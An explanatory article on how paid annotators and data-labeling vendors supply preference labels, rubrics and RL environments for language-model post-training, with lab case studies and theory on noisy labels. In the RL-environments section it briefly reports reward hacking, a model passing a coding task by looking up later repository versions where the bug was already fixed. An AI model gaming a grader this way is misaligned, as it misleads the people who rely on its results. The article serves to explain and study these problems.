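# Data-labeling vendors and paid human feedback in language model alignment

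## How paid human judgment becomes a training signal

Data-labeling vendors sell human-made data for training and testing AI systems, or the labour to make it. Their best-known customers are large language model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The workers, called annotators, write answers for a model to imitate. They also compare and grade the model's answers and, increasingly, devise tasks for it to practise on. Some are generalists who pick up hourly work on a website, while others are doctors, lawyers or programmers whom vendors recruit for their professional knowledge.

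In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it doesn't consistently answer questions, admit ignorance or decline dangerous requests. Labs train it to do these things in a second stage, post-training, and most of what they buy from data-labeling vendors is for that stage.

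### Demonstrations and comparisons

The simplest product is a demonstration. An annotator receives a prompt and writes the response that a good assistant would give. The lab then trains the model further on these pairs, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the model) so that each word of the written response becomes more probable. This process, called supervised fine-tuning, works well for teaching a format or a manner. However, the model also imitates the annotators' mistakes, and good responses are slow and expensive to write.

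People can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an online course on post-training. So labs also buy preference labels, which record that an annotator judged one response to a prompt better than another. In an invented example, a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The annotator, a pharmacist, sees two responses.

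| Response A | Response B |
|---|---|
| Yes. Ibuprofen is available without a prescription and most people tolerate it well. Take it with food. | Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and together with lisinopril it can strain the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice. |

The pharmacist marks B as much better and explains that A leaves out the interaction between the two drugs. Many interfaces record the strength of the preference as well as its direction. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that allowed no ties, and a five-point scale used elsewhere with a tie in the middle. Most labs discard the strength before training and keep only which response was preferred.

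A pile of such verdicts is not yet something a model can train on, because it covers only the responses that annotators happened to see. The lab therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. The link between scores and verdicts is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ is

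P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.9 and A a score of 0.4, the gap is 1.5, and the formula puts the chance that an annotator prefers B at about 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the verdicts in the dataset as probable as possible. A verdict for B would produce only a small loss here, because the model already gave that outcome a high probability. If the annotator chose A instead, the loss would be roughly eight times as large, and training would push the two scores closer together.

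Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, state the underlying assumption that the probability represents the preference of a whole population and each label is a random draw from it. A small gap between two scores can therefore mean that everyone found the responses about equally good, or that annotators were split between strong, opposite views. The reward model does not distinguish between these cases. It also combines accuracy, tone, length and formatting into one number, along with any effects of the annotators' backgrounds and the interface.

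With a reward model in hand, the lab can run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of text that annotators judged. Labs therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the starting model, the quantity to maximise is the average of

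r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets how short the leash is. A fixed stock of labels can in this way steer any number of new responses, and a systematic bias in the labels travels with it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. The penalised problem above has a known best solution: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference counts, that extra term cancels. What remains is

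P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β · log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Every quantity in it comes from the language model itself, so the lab can fit the model to the verdicts directly. For a vendor the choice between the two methods makes little difference, since both consume the same comparisons.

### Rubrics, automatic checks and simulated workplaces

A preference label records which response the annotator preferred, but not what that response got right, unless somebody reads the annotator's comment. A rubric makes the standard explicit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, in which each criterion can be checked separately. The most detailed rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, so the grader decides only whether a response does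 something, not how well it does it.

Researchers at the vendor Scale AI worked out one way to train on such lists. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own criteria, each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a language model acting as judge sets cⱼ to 1 if the response meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available weight that the response earns:

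reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this, with invented criteria and the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave their four categories.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
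| Suggests a safer painkiller | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions taking ibuprofen with food | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids telling the user to stop lisinopril | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Response B earns 3.6 of 3.9 points, a reward of 0.92. Response A earns 1.2 points, a reward of 0.31, mostly for avoiding a mistake it had no occasion to make. The table has no criterion for dosage, so a response that recommended a dangerous dose of paracetamol would lose no points. The expert contributes largely by foreseeing such omissions.

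Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which produced 16 responses to each prompt for a judge model to grade. In their best variant, the judge used the whole rubric to give one overall score, instead of the weights being added up. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 score without a rubric, this did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is arguably more informative, since a model trained on rubrics has an advantage on a test graded with them. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This supports the case for buying custom data, although in the main experiments language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

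Some tasks can be graded without a judge. A math problem may have a single numerical answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails. Labs call this kind of signal a verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues note that it is a rubric with one criterion, where an automatic check replaces the judge. People still have to write the problem and the check.

An RL environment extends this to work that takes many steps. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, describe two parts, the environment itself and the task. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the files, websites or programs that respond to them. The task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the outcome. In one of their examples, the model must fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the software tests.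 In another, the model works in a copy of Excel and must build a pivot table that matches a reference solution. The lab lets the model attempt each task many times and reinforces what it did in the successful attempts.

The process still depends on human judgment, but people now apply it when they design the task and the grader. A careless preference label adds a little noise to a large average, whereas a badly designed grader gives the model full marks for the wrong thing every time it finds the loophole. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to this problem, known as reward hacking, as the most important mark of quality. One described a model that could pass a coding task by looking up later versions of the repository, where the bug was already fixed.

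Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. The usual algorithms train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% at the start, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and one founder's remedy was to have a second annotator solve it blind. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a lab might discard the task.

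### Why demand moved

Labs concluded from OpenAI's o1, a late-2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, that this kind of reinforcement learning could produce large gains in reasoning. They then needed many more tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, described the labs in January as intensely focused on increasing the computing power they give to reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds reinforcement learning environments, that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing on each task during training. A task that teaches the model nothing wastes that money, even if the task itself was cheap.

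The range of tasks also widened. Barber and Denain found that code remained a major source of demand, that interest in mathematics might be shrinking, and that office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and making slides was growing fast. Rubrics help grade professional work, much of which has no single right answer. Chen and colleagues trace the spread of rubrics to the gap between what a program can verify and what users want.

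Vendors moved into RL environments as spending shifted there. According to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, Surge AI had set up an internal organisation for RL environments by September 2025 and was marketing them as its biggest product by August 2026. Mercor, which began as a hiring platform, bought the environment maker Deeptune, a deal that *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported in July. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a business news site, describes the same change in China, from labels to tasks, environments and verifiers, which are the programs or judges that decide whether a task is complete.

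Much of this testimony comes from people who sell environments, and Mercor's account in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* is a sales pitch about leaving "low-skilled" crowd work behind. But buyers describe the same shift as sellers, and they are purchasing environments. Labs also still use comparisons, because they have no automatic check for qualities such as a kinder tone or a better poem.

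### One order from brief to acceptance

Contracts and instructions in this trade are mostly confidential, so a project is easiest to explain with an imaginary example. Suppose a lab finds that its model often misses dangerous combinations of medicines and decides to buy 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 rubrics.

The lab's researchers write a brief specifying what the model gets wrong, where the prompts will come from, who may judge the answers (practising pharmacists, for example), the data format, the deadline, and whether the vendor may sell the same material to anyone else. Small buyers can have trouble finding a vendor. Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, says that access depends on relationships, and that vendors are short of supply and tend to favour buyers with large budgets and famous names.

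The buyer and vendor then agree on guidelines, which determine what the labels mean more than any later step does. They cover questions such as whether a correct but curt answer beats a friendly one with a small error, and whether "ask your doctor" is a good answer or an evasion. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions, which explained how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, but later took them down. Most labs have never made theirs public.

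Next the vendor recruits workers, which for this order would mean checking pharmacists' licences and then setting a trial task. Contrary Research reports that Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation makes applicants pass tests that mimic the job. Those who pass read the guidelines and perhaps complete a short training module.

A pilot comes before the full run. Three pharmacists each judge the same 300 comparisons, and the lab's researchers read the results line by line. Say they find that a third of the disagreements arise because some pharmacists always prefer the more cautious answer, while others penalise caution that leaves the user with no advice. This reflects a gap in the guidelines rather than carelessness, so the lab adds a rule and the vendor runs the batch again. Discarding work at this stage is normal. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 as a series of batches,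 in which the goals narrow during an early ramp-up and the buyer throws out much of the first deliveries.

During production, the pharmacists work through a queue on a web page while the vendor checks for problems. A second pharmacist might review every rubric, and a senior reviewer might check a sample of all the work. Software flags people who answer implausibly fast or whose written reasons look machine-generated, which is a common worry. A researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain asked how a buyer could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs", and called motivation and quality control the grunt work of the business. A founder told them that managing experts is harder than finding them.

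The vendor also hides gold items in the queue, tasks for which it already has a trusted answer. For example, a pharmacist should not prefer a response that doubles the safe dose of a drug. According to Contrary Research, Surge uses hidden quizzes of this sort together with manual review and machine-learning tools. Liu and colleagues observe that a preference comparison usually has no true label, because two conscientious annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. A vendor can therefore build gold items only from lopsided cases, which show whether an annotator is paying attention but not whether the annotator handles close calls well. Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same label to the same item, can count an honest difference of opinion on a close call as an error.

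Each delivery is a file containing prompts, responses, verdicts, reasons, rubrics, and a code in place of each annotator's name. The lab inspects a sample before it accepts the batch. It may also run an ablation, training one copy of a model with the new data and another without it, to see whether the data helps. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese model developers now do this and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. If the batch isn't good enough, the vendor can have annotators redo the faulty part under clearer guidelines, or the lab can filter out the worst items and keep the rest. An ablation will seldom identify who was at fault. Liu and colleagues call the finished model's performance an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for any one annotator's effort, so the lab and the vendor may disagree about the cause of a disappointing result.

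### Who sells what

How much of that sequence the vendor handles depends on its type. On an open crowd marketplace, the buyer does nearly all of it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which dates from 2005, the buyer posts small tasks at a set price for any eligible worker to take, writes the instructions, sets the entry requirements and decides which work to approve. Prolific began by supplying academic researchers with participants for surveys and experiments, and its selling point is that buyers can filter participants by background. It too has turned towards the newer products, and its guide to RL environments describes verifier quality as the next limit on the progress of AI agents.

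Managed services run the whole project and sell the finished data. Surge AI, founded in 2020, charges by the project and draws on more than a million gig workers. Most of them reach it through Data Annotation, a website that does not mention Surge. Contrary Research says that Surge also sells ready-made datasets and red-teaming, in which annotators try to make a model break its own safety rules. Scale AI, founded in 2016, built two work platforms, Remotasks for labeling images and Outlier for language models.

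Mercor and Handshake started in recruitment, and they mainly offer labs access to people with credentials, whom they can quickly form into teams. Mercor was founded in 2023. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), puts its network at more than five million experts. Handshake spent a decade connecting students with employers before it entered the market in 2025, with a network of 18 million students and alumni. The scarcest skills command high rates, and recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

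An outsourcing firm such as Sama puts annotators in an office. Sama built its business on staff in Kenya and Uganda who work under supervisors, on the company's equipment. A buyer gets a stable team and tighter control of its data than it would have with freelancers on their own laptops. This arrangement suits large volumes of routine labeling better than a sudden need for many specialists, such as cardiologists.

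The makers of RL environments are closer to software companies. Contrary Research notes that Mechanize and Prime Intellect never ran a labeling business. They deliver a working simulation with tasks and graders. Some makers sell the same environment to several labs. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much.

These boundaries have blurred. Surge, like Mercor, recruits doctors and lawyers, and Mercor has owned copies of hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise since it bought Deeptune. Barber and Denain asked what the established vendors add when they sell environments. One founder answered that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Labs still do some of the work themselves, which avoids the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities from a supplier that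 may also work for their rivals.

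## What AI labs' own papers say about the feedback they buy

Labs now publish little about the human feedback they buy. But between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described in some detail how they found and screened annotators, and how often the annotators agreed with them. These papers are the buyers' main first-hand accounts of the trade.

### OpenAI's two attempts at summaries

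For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their software sent Scale a prompt with four responses, and Scale returned an annotator's choice of the best one. The researchers explained the task with short instructions and about 100 examples they had judged themselves. The style tasks needed only 5,000 labels, while each summary task used up to 60,000.

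Scale handled quality control. For its gold items, it used tasks on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and it dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers measured the result only afterwards, by labeling a sample themselves. Two researchers picked the same response about 61% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A researcher and an annotator agreed 44% of the time on cheerful style and 38% on Reddit summaries. (The main text gives 38% and 46%, but the appendix lists those as the rates between pairs of annotators.)

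The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The most heavily trained ones did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and annotators preferred their output to summaries written by people. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some annotators may also have treated copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators had judged summaries by a different standard from the one the researchers wanted to teach the model. The researchers had trouble catching this mismatch because labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the model might already have learned from that person's work.

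In another run, a programming mistake reversed both the reward and the penalty for drifting from ordinary text. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord on a Toyota assembly line that would let any annotator stop the training.

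A year later OpenAI tried the Reddit summaries again. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) recalled the earlier mismatch in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and managed the annotators much more closely. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. In paid training, new annotators could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. OpenAI built the website they worked on, ran a chat room for their questions, held office hours and occasional video calls, and fired the weakest performers. Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

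On the comparisons the researchers checked most thoroughly, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Annotators now chose between two options instead of four, so guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. But annotators now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, whereas in 2019 they had done so much less often. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unstated criteria rather than carelessness.

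The summaries improved too, but closer management was not the only change. The models were larger, labels arrived in batches, and the training method was different. Some stricter quality control did not help. When Stiennon and colleagues excluded the annotators who agreed least with others, the reward model did not improve. Labels that annotators had marked as uncertain were still worth including.

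### From summaries to assistants

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a target average score of 6 out of 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers wanted a varied team but said they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

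For the reward model, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the dataset held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers removed ties. These comparisons are not independent judgments, since each ranking produces several of them. To save money, the researchers usually had only one annotator look at each prompt.

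The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same sources without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so agreement at this level evidently did not depend on the screening. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit their habits. OpenAI used the second group, which had supplied no training data, to check for this problem. The original annotators preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and the second group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. That answers part of the worry, but people from the same vendors may share the same habits.

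The feedback also depended on the instructions annotators received. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were the qualities the researchers really cared about. When someone asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had asked annotators to reward humility about what one can know.

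OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) says openly that its model learned the preferences of a particular group, made up of the annotators, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts were used. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The paper does not claim to have captured human values in general. It also reports a survey of the annotators, which 19 answered. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, or about four people. Nearly 90% of respondents agreed that the pay was fair, but their employer ran the survey, which may have influenced their answers.

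Anthropic did far less screening. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers directly on Mechanical Turk and Upwork. On Mechanical Turk they invited people in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried the site's general and international workers and judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

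The researchers reviewed the most prolific contributors, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, rather than testing everyone. They judged them on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good at choosing between responses. The annotators largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking, although a small group produced most of the data. The finished dataset has about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 people still accounted for 80% of them, each made around 6,500 on average.

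About 44,000 of the comparisons concern harm. For these, annotators tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then picked the worse of two responses. The other 118,000 concern helpfulness. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. Annotators often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

Bai and colleagues found that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. They called this poor, but suspected that the sample was unusually hard. The reward model, though trained on the annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, plausibly because training on many choices averages out individual mistakes. If so, low agreement is less damaging than it looks, provided that the annotators' errors are not all biased in the same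 direction.

Meta's paper on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, describes a much larger purchase. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of labs' documentation. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, marked how much better the chosen one was on a four-step scale, and recorded whether each response was safe. To select people to write demonstrations, Meta tested candidates on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics, and grading and writing responses. It is unclear whether the annotators who supplied preference labels also took these tests. Meta did not disclose how many annotators there were or who they were.

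Meta also used public datasets to get its reward models started. One was Anthropic's, so the choices of a small group of workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork helped shape Meta's model too.

| Paper | Recruitment | Annotators | Preference data | Agreement | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Scale AI | No figure | 5,000 labels (style), up to 60,000 (summaries) | 38–44% with researchers; chance is 25% | None |
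| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | At least 36, thanked by name | 64,832 comparisons | 77% with researchers | 45% American, 30% Filipino (21 replies) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | 33,000 prompts, 4–9 ranked responses each | 73% among annotators | About 75% under 35, 90% with a degree (19 replies) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | About 20 made most of the data | 162,000 comparisons | 63% with researchers | US-based, 68% White, over 70% with a degree |
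| Llama 2, 2023, as summarised by Chalkidis | No details | No figure | About 1.4 million comparisons | No figure | None |

The agreement rates in the table can't be used to rank the labs, because they depend on who is compared with whom and on how hard the items were. Label counts understate the work involved. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Scale discarded the work of weak annotators, and that their own totals included only the labels they used.

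### What later documents leave out

Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, used ten questions to assess the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Three questions were about goals: what the developers want the model to do, who decided this, and which goal takes priority when two conflict. Three were about collecting the feedback: how annotation works, how the lab hires and prepares annotators, and where the prompts come from. The other four were about the preference data: whether the lab filters it, how much there is, how the lab uses it in training, and whether the lab publishes it. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account.

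Labs usually made clear the annotation format, in which annotators see two or more responses and choose or rank them. They disclosed much less about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the labels. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families earned high grades, and only for their early releases. For the first Gemma model, Google said little beyond that it had collected pairs of preferences from human raters. Alibaba said that annotators ranked responses for Qwen 2, but not how it had found them. Of the labs behind the six families, only Anthropic had published its preference data.

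The audit is one person's reading, and it contains some errors. Chalkidis wonders how OpenAI's customers could have ranked responses without training, but the customers only wrote prompts, and contractors did the ranking. Chalkidis also assumes that the 53% of InstructGPT respondents who identified as Southeast Asian lived in that region, although the question was about ethnicity. These errors hardly affect the audit's finding about documents that disclosed little, because both concern the InstructGPT paper, which disclosed a great deal.

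These papers also may not describe how the labs trained their released products. Chalkidis uses the work of Bai and colleagues as the main source on the first Claude model because Anthropic released no other documentation for it. But that work describes a research project, and Anthropic may have changed the annotators, instructions or amount of feedback before releasing the product.

The newest document in the audit is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025. A system card is a report that a lab publishes alongside a model, mostly about its abilities and safety tests. Chalkidis found these statements about the people who supply feedback:

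- Anthropic wrote in 2024, for Claude 3, that it works with several data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. It listed their tasks as choosing preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against a range of criteria, and trying to expose safety weaknesses. The Claude 4 card of May 2025 has a similar passage.
- Google stated for the first Gemini models that all its data collection met Google DeepMind's own best practices, which draw on sourcing guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from the industry. It said that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" projects, without specifying whether preference labeling was one of them.
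- Meta mentioned in the model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, that it combines human-generated data from "our vendors" with synthetic data to reduce safety risks.
- OpenAI said for GPT-4 that it had collected additional comparisons, but added nothing about the people who made them. For GPT-5 it did not explain how it used human feedback, or whether it used any.

Anthropic's statement is the most informative about what annotators do. None of the quoted passages names a vendor or country, or gives a pay rate or the number of workers.

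### Hidden labour or trade secrets

Chalkidis calls this silence "labor obfuscation", because it obscures how much a technology depends on human work. Journalists have reported since 2023 that labs outsource much of the work to poorer countries, and the labs do not acknowledge this in their documents. Chalkidis accepts that labs may be silent partly because their data methods are trade secrets, but gives more weight to other explanations: labs have turned their attention to reasoning, images and agents; they may have nothing new to report about human feedback; and they rely increasingly on AI feedback.

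Labs can reasonably withhold some of what the audit looked for as trade secrets. A competitor could use a lab's prompts, guidelines and filters. Even annotators' professions would reveal something about a lab's plans, since a request for pharmacists suggests that it is trying to improve its medical answers. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold where annotators live or their minimum pay. OpenAI published annotators' nationalities and education levels in 2022, which is unlikely to have helped a rival, and Google described its sourcing standards without revealing any methods.

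But in the years when labs published less about annotators, they also published less about prompts, filtering and data volume. A lab that mainly wanted to hide its workers could have kept publishing the rest, and Anthropic would have had little reason to mention data workers at all. The record fits a general decline in openness about data methods better than a specific effort to conceal labour, though either way readers learn little about who did the work.

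Two of the other explanations look weaker. Labs have plenty that is new to report, because they have moved from buying simple comparisons to buying rubrics, RL environments and the time of licensed professionals. As for AI feedback, Chalkidis quotes Meta as saying that most of the training data for Llama 3 came from models, but that describes only the volume of data. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human labels can score any number of responses, so the human share of the data is a poor guide to how much annotators contributed to a model.

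Labs may also not know some details about the feedback they buy. When OpenAI managed its own annotators in 2020, it could survey them and thank them by name. In 2019, it had bought labels through Scale's software, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that Scale did not show customers how much work it discarded while finding good annotators. Anthropic likewise says that platforms engage and manage its data workers. A lab in that position could name its vendors, but it would have to rely on them for information about who the annotators were and what they earned.

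## Theory of noisy labels, monitoring and pay

A lab that depends on its vendor for information about annotators can still study their labels. Liu and colleagues asked how much carelessness a buyer can detect in preference labels and how to pay annotators so that they take care. They answered with theorems about a simplified model of an annotator and simulations based on public datasets. They did not test the theory on working annotators, so its value depends on how well its assumptions match real work.

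### What inattention does to a label

In the model, an annotator attends to each comparison with probability η and otherwise picks a response at random. Write p for the share of the relevant population that prefers response B. An attentive annotator chooses B with probability p and a guesser chooses it half the time, so

P(label favours B) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 90% of pharmacists would prefer B, and the annotator is attentive 80% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. B then receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, or 82%, of the labels. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two reward scores equals the log-odds of the preference, log[p/(1 − p)]. The reward model should learn a gap of 2.20, but it learns a gap of 1.52 from these labels.

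| True preference for B | Correct gap | Rate and gap at η = 0.8 | Rate and gap at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58%, 0.32 | 56%, 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82%, 1.52 | 74%, 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89%, 2.11 | 79%, 1.35 |

More labels of the same quality would not fix this, since they would only estimate the 82% more precisely. The reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but it understates the strongest preferences most. At η = 0.8, B can win at most 90% of the labels however good it is, so a mildly dangerous answer and a lethal one may end up with similar scores.

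Random guessing is also fairly harmless carelessness, because the errors don't consistently favour one kind of response. Annotators might instead pick the longer response whenever they hurry. In the example, B would then win 92% of the labels when it was the longer response and 72% when it was the shorter, and the reward model would learn to favour length. The theory also assumes each annotator has the same η on every item, but attention probably drops on long or tedious ones.

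### Checking work that has no answer key

If one pharmacist in ten prefers answer A, that preference is not a mistake, so only a pattern across many items can show that an annotator was guessing.

A second annotator attends 60% of the time and therefore picks the majority's choice in 74% of cases. Suppose the buyer has 100 comparisons for which it knows that 90% of people prefer a particular response. On average, the first annotator will side with the majority 82 times and the second 74 times, but chance typically moves each count by about four. If the buyer sets the pass mark at 78, it will fail the first annotator about 12% of the time and pass the second about 21% of the time. Reducing both error rates to 5% would take about 290 comparisons.

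Buyers seldom know the majority's view. The usual method is to have an expert, such as a senior annotator, label the same items, and then to count the matches. Write pₑ for the probability that the expert prefers B, and let c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) for each item. If c̄ is the average of c over all items, and the expert is fully attentive, Liu and colleagues show that

P(match) = (1 + c̄η)/2

The value of c is close to 1 when the population and the expert both strongly favour the same response, and close to 0 when either is undecided. If p and pₑ are both 0.9, c is 0.64, and telling the two annotators apart with a 5% error rate takes about 520 checks. If both are 0.6, c is 0.04, and a fully attentive annotator would match the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always guessed.

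Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the number of items needed to assess one annotator, assuming an ideal checker who knows how the whole population would divide on every item. Even this checker needs 100 to 500 items on three of four public datasets, but far fewer on the fourth, because most of its comparisons are clear-cut. The population's preferences are estimates, some of them from GPT-4's ratings or a reward model. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment could mean checking a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a buyer able to pay for so much expert time could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

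They propose a cheaper method, self-consistency monitoring. The buyer slips some comparisons back into the queue and sees whether the annotator makes the same choice again. A guesser will do so half the time. An attentive annotator may also waver, and if δ/2 is the probability of a changed answer, then

P(match) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This has the same form as the expert check, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Repeats therefore require fewer items than the expert check when 1 − δ exceeds c̄, that is, when attentive people agree with themselves more reliably than with the expert. If they changed 5% of their answers (δ = 0.1), about 200 repeats would separate the two annotators. The buyer pays for some labels twice but saves the expert's fee.

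The advantage depends on δ, which Liu and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They set it at 0.02 in their main simulations of pay and tried values up to 0.20, but real people may be much less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether chatbot users like responses that draw on their personal details. Ten participants repeated 75 judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of cases, or 74% when their first preference had been strong. By the formula, 68% implies that (1 − δ)η is 0.36. Either these people were far less consistent than Liu and colleagues assumed, or they were attending to little more than a third of the items. But the sample is small, and counting a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch makes the participants look less consistent.

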